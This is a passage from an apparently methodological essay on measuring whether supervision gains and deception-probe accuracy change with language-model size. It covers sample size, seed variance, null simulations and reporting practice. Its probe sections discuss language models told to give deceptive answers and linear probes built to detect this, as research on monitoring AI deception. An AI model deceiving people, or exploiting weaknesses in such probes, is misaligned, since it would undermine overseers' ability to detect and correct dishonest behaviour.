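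I think Kumar is probably right that the decline is an artifact, but the study doesn't identify the cause. Testing the plain-trained probes at every layer of all four models, on the same set of styled answers, would show how much of the decline comes from the choice of layer. Kumar didn't run the second experiment on the 1-billion and 12-billion models.

### Reversed scores and a falling baseline

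The tests on other kinds of deception also show an apparent decline, with original averages of 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 from the smallest model to the largest. Kumar concludes that deception becomes more domain-specific with scale, but some of the scores are far below 0.5. One probe on the largest model has an AUROC of 0.147, so it usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing its output would give 0.853.

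If we reverse every score below 0.5, the averages become 0.63, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.67, with no clear trend. The original averages are the right ones for somebody who wants to use the probe on a new kind of deception, because they wouldn't know to reverse it. The reversed ones are closer to what we want if the question is whether the probe's direction carries any information about the new kind. (They are biased upwards, since reversing low scores turns chance variation into apparent success.)

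Kumar also compared the probes on plain answers with a classifier that uses only the words of the answer. The probes' advantage in AUROC rose with model size, from 0.442 to 0.446, 0.513 and 0.522, and Kumar infers that larger models encode deception in ways increasingly distinct from the surface text. But the probes' own scores barely changed, so almost all of the increase must come from a fall in the word classifier's AUROC, from about 0.557 to 0.478.

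A baseline below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and Kumar acknowledges that this inflates the advantage. If we count such baselines as 0.5, the advantage still rises, from 0.442 to 0.500. But with about 400 test answers, each baseline near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the baseline's fall from 0.557 to 0.478 could be partly noise. If the fall is real, the word-based classifier was worse at recognising larger models' false answers, which is evidence about the text rather than the activations.

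It is also unclear whether these probes detect lies. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" cases, the model gave the correct answer despite being instructed to deceive. The probes did equally well whether the answer was correct or wrong, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000 for the two models Kumar checked. They may detect an intention to deceive, or only the instruction to do so. Kumar considers the second more likely.

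The division into successful and failed lies isn't fully reliable either. The check only looked for the exact reference answer, so it counted one response that said "World War II" instead of "WWII" as a successful lie.

### Studies in which probes improve with size

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend in *Caught in the Act*. They asked models from the Qwen 2.5 family to argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions, then trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes' accuracy was near chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 80% on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. It was about 90% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek variant with extra training for reasoning.

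The two studies disagree most about small models. Kumar's probe on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model was 98% accurate on plain answers, so a probe can distinguish instructed deception from honesty even in a small model. Differences in model family, task and prompts evidently matter more here than a few hundred million parameters. The DeepSeek variant's 10-point advantage over Qwen at the same size also shows how much training can matter.

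Larger models were better at following the instruction to deceive. An evaluator classified 66.5% of responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as deceptive, compared with 79.2% from the 14-billion-parameter model. If the probe classified the other responses as honest, its accuracy on a balanced test could be at most about 83% for the small model and 90% for the large one. That could explain a rise of 6 or 7 points, but not a 30-point rise. Boxo and colleagues also describe filtering out arguments that don't follow the instructions, which should reduce the difference between models but could leave each with a different set of examples.

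They single out the width of the activations as a key reason for the improvement. Width increased along with everything else about the models, so their results can't separate its effect from that of capability. One test would be to compress the 14-billion-parameter model's activations to the width of the smallest model's and train the probe again. If accuracy stayed near 80%, width would not explain the improvement.

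Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions in the activations that encode deception. They trained a probe, removed the direction it found, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

Width alone could produce some of that increase. In the earlier case with 1,200 training examples, only one direction carries signal, but the probe finds it imperfectly. Removing the probe's direction eliminates 51% of the squared separation with 1,152 activations and only 18% with 5,376. The wider model would need more rounds of removal even though both models have a single true direction.

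Burns and colleagues found a gap between linear probes (72%) and fine-tuning (82%), which shows that a linear probe can miss much of what a model can do. They probed only the final layer, though, and an earlier one might have done better. They also don't give separate averages for each model size, so we can't tell from this gap whether probes improve or decline with scale.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training a new probe on correct ones. The new probe reached 78%, which closed 60% of the gap between probing and fine-tuning. Training on imperfect labels had made the correct answers easier to recover with a linear probe. Researchers who probed a base model at one size and a fine-tuned model at another could mistake a 6-point difference like this for an effect of size.

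## How can a study tell a real decline from an artifact?

A claim that gains shrink with scale depends on at least four scores, one with and one without supervision at each of two model sizes. Each score contains some error, so before training anything, a researcher should calculate how many test questions are needed to detect the decline.

### Sample size

Suppose supervision adds 10 points to a small model's accuracy and 5 points to a large model's, with all four accuracies near 80%. The researcher wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the decline if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. On n questions, each score has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/n. If the four errors are independent, their variances add up to 0.64/n, and the number of questions needed for each score is

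n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.64 / 0.05² ≈ 2,000

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting the small model's 10-point gain by itself would take only about 250 questions, so a test large enough to detect that supervision helps can be eight times too small to detect that it helps less. Detecting a decline from 10 points to 8 would take about 12,600 questions.

Scoring every model on the same questions reduces these numbers, just as it reduces the error in PGR. If a model's answers with and without supervision have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ. (Correlations between the two model sizes cancel out if they are all about equal.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models question by question. On most tests, the difference between two models had about the same variance as one model's score, which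 is half the variance independent scores would give. That implies a ρ of about 0.5, which reduces the requirement from 2,000 questions to 1,000.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version of the sample-size formula and recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test. The worked example behind this recommendation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 where Miller's formula gives 1/12. With the correct variance, detecting a 3-point difference between two models would take about 730 questions instead of 969, and detecting a difference between two such differences would take about 1,450.

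These numbers apply only if the questions are independent. MGSM has the same mathematics questions in several languages, and Miller found that its standard error was 1.9 times as large after accounting for the repetition. With that much repetition, a study would need about 7,000 questions to match the precision of 2,000 independent ones. Weak-supervision studies have the same problem if they split each multiple-choice question into several question-answer pairs and count every pair separately.

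Generated answers add another source of noise, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across repeated runs of the same models, with the largest variation on small mathematics tests. Wang estimates that for two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant if the scores are treated as independent, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and also averaging over repeated answers. Averaging doesn't help on tasks scored directly from the model's probabilities, which don't change from run to run.

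### Variation between training runs

More test questions don't reduce the variation that comes from training. In the example, detecting a 5-point decline requires a total variance of at most 3.2 squared points. If each of the four scores has a standard deviation of 1 point across fine-tuning seeds, using a single run per score contributes 4 squared points of variance, which already exceeds that limit.

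| Fine-tuning runs per score | Questions needed, independent scores | Questions needed, paired (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 2 | 5,400 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 3,500 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 2,700 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 2,300 | 1,150 |

One point is a realistic amount of variation in the student's score. The variation in PGR that Cui and colleagues found on science questions corresponds to 0.3 to 1.9 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning with only the seed changed, and found that training variation was about twice the usual error bar. The paper's earlier comparisons of training recipes had not accounted for this variation.

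Scores also vary between pretraining runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores ranged from 0.2 points on HellaSwag to 2.2 on COPA, which has only 100 questions. This variation exceeded one standard error on 5 of the 14 tests, although Madaan and colleagues describe it as generally well below the 95% confidence interval, which extends almost two standard errors each way.

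### Four sizes and one family

Suppose a study measures the gain perfectly at four sizes in one model family. If size has no effect but gains differ between models for other reasons, the gain will still shrink at every step up in size one time in 24. It will either shrink at every step or grow at every step one time in 12, so a two-sided test based on the order of the gains can't reach the 5% level. A straight-line fit reaches that level only if the correlation between gain and size is stronger than 0.95 in either direction. More test questions wouldn't help, because there would still be only four models. Such a study can suggest a direction, but it can't estimate the slope with any confidence or show that other families behave the same way.

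Training each size several times at least shows how much models of the same size differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this for five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It added nine pretraining runs at each size, bringing the total to ten per size and producing about 7,000 new snapshots. Training was mostly stable, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, and none at smaller sizes, had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy.

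A study that picked one run at random for each size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier as its largest model. If that model also gained less from supervision, the results would show a decline at the largest size, where the study was testing for one.

van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes on seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and sentiment. The probes' accuracy, measured by F1 score, rose with model size, and the result was consistent across seeds. A measure based on description length gave a less uniform picture. Relative to an untrained model, the code was 5 to 10 percentage points shorter for larger models on tasks about meaning, but about equally long at all sizes on tasks about grammar. Repeating the training can therefore confirm a probe trend without settling which measure of it is the right one.

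### Simulating a study in which nothing declines

The sample-size formula assumes that the measurement is noisy but unbiased. A simulated null also accounts for bias. The researcher simulates scores for models that all benefit equally from supervision, runs them through the study's own analysis, and counts how often a decline appears.

Suppose a study has ten tasks with 100 questions each. Before supervision, its small student scores about 70% on every task and its large student about 90%. The study reports gains in percentage points and drops a task for any model that scored above 90% before supervision, on the grounds that it was too easy. The simulation goes as follows:

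1. Choose a constant gain, such as 0.6 in log-odds. This takes the small student from 70% to 81.0% and the large one from 90% to 94.3%.
2. Draw a random score for each student on each 100-question task, before and after supervision. If the variation between training runs is known, add it here.
3. Calculate the gains in points. They average 11.0 for the small student and 4.3 for the large one.
4. Apply the filter. The small student keeps all its tasks and the large one loses about 45% of them. The remaining tasks are the ones where its first score was unluckily low, which raises its average gain to 6.4 points.
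5. Average the gains over the remaining tasks and run the study's significance test on the difference.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times.

By a normal approximation, the average simulated drop is about 4.6 points, and roughly 40% of the simulated studies report a significant decline, compared with 2.5% for an unbiased test. Without the filter, about 85% would report one, so the filter's bias partly cancels another bias in this case. A drop of 5 points in a real study would be close to the average expected under the null, but a drop of at least 10 points would occur in only about 1% of the simulations.

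Adding questions makes a biased analysis more misleading, because it reduces the noise without removing the false decline. With 1,000 questions per task and no filter, nearly every simulated study would report a significant decline.

The result also depends on the assumption that the true gain is constant in log-odds. Rerunning the simulation with a gain that instead removes a constant share of errors would show how much this assumption matters. For a study of PGR, the simulation also has to include the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling. If the study used one supervisor score for the whole curve, the simulation has to do the same.

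### A joint model of the answers

Averaging gains by task discards information about individual questions. A joint model uses every answer and estimates the other influences on the score at the same time:

log-odds(correct) = a + item + task + family + seed + b × size + c × supervision + d × (size × supervision)

Here "item" is the easiness of a question, and "task", "family" and "seed" allow for differences between tasks, model families and training runs. Size is the number of tenfold increases over the smallest model, and supervision is 1 for answers given after supervision and 0 for the baseline. The claim that gains shrink with scale means that d is negative. If c is 0.8 and d is −0.2, the gain is 0.8 for the smallest model, 0.6 for one ten times larger and 0.4 for one a hundred times larger.

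Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend models of this general kind for benchmarks. These models can estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source. *Skewed Score* (2025) applies a similar model to automated graders, with terms for whether a particular grader treats a particular question differently. The size-by-supervision term has the same form as these grader-by-question terms.

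The statistical model must also let the gain from supervision vary between tasks, families and training runs. Otherwise, it would treat 2,000 answers from each of four language models as 8,000 independent pieces of evidence about the effect of size, and the interval around d would be much too narrow. With only four language models, an interval that accounts for this variation will usually be wide.

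Adding an interaction between supervision and item difficulty to the statistical model keeps a treatment that works best on easy questions from being mistaken for one that works best on small models. Gilbert and colleagues found a similar confusion in education. A weak-to-strong study can also include the strong ceiling's answers as a third condition, so that the same statistical model estimates the shortfall from that ceiling.

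Even a joint model can't separate the effect of size from that of family unless the families overlap in size.

For a probe study, the outcome is whether the probe classified an example correctly, and the baseline is a text-only classifier on the same example. The study plan should specify the probe's layer and weight penalty, because no term in the statistical model can correct for choosing them after seeing the test scores.

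### What each explanation predicts

If a decline appears, the researcher can change one part of the measurement at a time. The table shows what should happen to the decline under each explanation. A dash means the change isn't relevant.

| Explanation | Widen the gap | Change the metric | Add harder items | Hold the recipe fixed | Fix the probe layer in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from a small gap | fades | fades in points | fades if the gap widens | remains | – |
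| Rising strong ceiling | remains in PGR | disappears in points | usually remains | remains | – |
| Test too easy for large models | little change | fades in log-odds, unless scores are perfect | fades | remains | remains |
| Choice of metric | little change | disappears or reverses | may change direction | remains | remains |
| Different training recipes | remains | remains | remains | disappears | remains |
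| Choice of probe layer | – | remains | may remain | remains | disappears |
| Real decline | remains | remains on all reasonable metrics | remains or becomes clearer | remains | remains |

The pattern across columns is more informative than any single column. Suppose PGR falls from 60% to 30% as students grow. If the fall remains when a weaker supervisor widens every gap, noise is an unlikely explanation. If the gain in points is the same at every size, PGR has fallen only because the ceiling rose. If the gain in points also falls, including on harder questions and with matched recipes, a real decline becomes the best explanation.

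Each change can have side effects. A weaker supervisor produces worse labels, and harder questions may test a different skill. A real decline could also be limited to one kind of question, and would then fade when the researcher added other kinds. Researchers should therefore write down their predictions before making the changes.

### Looking for a hidden decline

A study that finds no decline may have had little chance of finding one. The researcher can estimate that chance by giving the large student in the simulation a gain of 0.3 instead of 0.6. If a decline counts as real only when it exceeds 95% of the drops simulated under the null, a study with ten 100-question tasks and the filter would detect the halved gain only about 20% of the time. Pooling all the questions, removing the filter and working in log-odds would raise that to about 43%, and raising it further would require more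 questions.

To claim that gains are stable, researchers should specify in advance the largest decline they would consider unimportant, then test whether the data rule out a larger one. This is an equivalence test, and it needs more data than detecting a decline. In the first example, with accuracies near 80%, ruling out a change of more than 2 points would take about 13,700 questions per score, or 6,900 with pairing.

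A positive control tests whether the full analysis can detect a known decline. The researcher could create such a decline by replacing enough of the largest student's weak labels with random ones to halve its gain in a pilot run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design by Kaplan (2026) that combines known positive controls with paired comparisons, equivalence bounds set in advance, and a null test on two samples from the same model. The same design would suit a study of supervision, where the null test would compare two sets of fine-tuning runs at one model size.

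Some problems that can hide a decline are visible without further experiments. The researcher should check that the supervisor stayed the same as the students grew, that the small models didn't score too close to chance for a gain from supervision to show, and that a flat average doesn't combine rising gains on some tasks with falling gains on others.

### What a group can do without retraining large models

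Few groups can pretrain even one large model, so if a study had to pretrain ten copies at each size, only a handful of companies could study the question. Methods that need less compute measure part of the variation.

A study can estimate how much scores vary between training runs by comparing snapshots from the end of a single pretraining run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with ten different sets of starting weights and ten data orders. Across benchmarks, variation between the last snapshots of one run closely tracked variation between starting weights (R² of 0.82) and between data orders (0.86). On ARC Challenge, the last 30 snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter model differed by up to 1.7 points.

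A weak-supervision study could fine-tune a student from each of several late snapshots to see how much the gain varies. But a high R² shows only that the same benchmarks are noisy by both measures; the amounts of noise may still differ. Snapshots also can't show that a whole run is an outlier, like the two that van der Wal and colleagues found.

Another partial answer is to repeat only the fine-tuning, which most groups can afford. This leaves out variation from pretraining, although some of that cancels when the gain is calculated, because a lucky pretraining run can raise a model's score both with and without supervision. Running the same weak-supervision experiment on all 50 PolyPythias models would directly measure how much the gain still varies between pretraining seeds at each size. The result might not apply to much larger models, and all 50 models score near chance on several standard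 tests, including ARC Challenge and WinoGrande.

A less noisy metric can also save computation. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models by the variation between snapshots. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, this ratio was 2.0 for the usual pass rate and 41.8 for a measure based on the probability of the correct answer. Madaan and colleagues found that continuous metrics had less relative noise on all ten tests they compared. But the probability of the correct answer can decline without a decline in accuracy, so the smoother metric should supplement the one in the claim.

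Reanalysing published results takes the fewest resources. Heineman and colleagues released 900,000 benchmark results covering about 200 million individual answers. Individual answers can show differences between models that average scores hide. For example, the PolyPythias runs at a given size had similar accuracies on two science tests, but their answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A researcher who assumed that models with equal scores make the same mistakes would overestimate how much pairing their answers by question reduces the noise in a comparison.

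### What to report

Miller recommends that papers report the number of questions, the number of independent groups of questions, and standard errors, along with the paired differences between models and the correlations between their scores. To judge a claim about shrinking gains, readers also need all the scores at every model size, including the strong ceiling and the untrained baseline where the study has them. They need to know how many training runs there were, how much their results varied, the rule for dropping tasks, and the smallest decline the study could reliably have detected.

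Papers should also report every comparison they made. If nothing changes with model size, a study that tests 22 independent tasks at the 5% level still has a 68% chance of finding at least one significant trend. *evalci* (2026), a software library, corrects for multiple comparisons across all pairs of models, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out. It can also calculate the sample size needed to compare two models whose answers are correlated.

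Official guidance is starting to cover these matters. NIST AI 800-2, a draft US guidance document on benchmark tests, recommends voluntary practices and includes a stage for analysing and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to it.

Publishing each model's answer to each question would let other researchers recalculate the standard errors, which may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If they are 50% too small, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate actually has a rate of about 33%.
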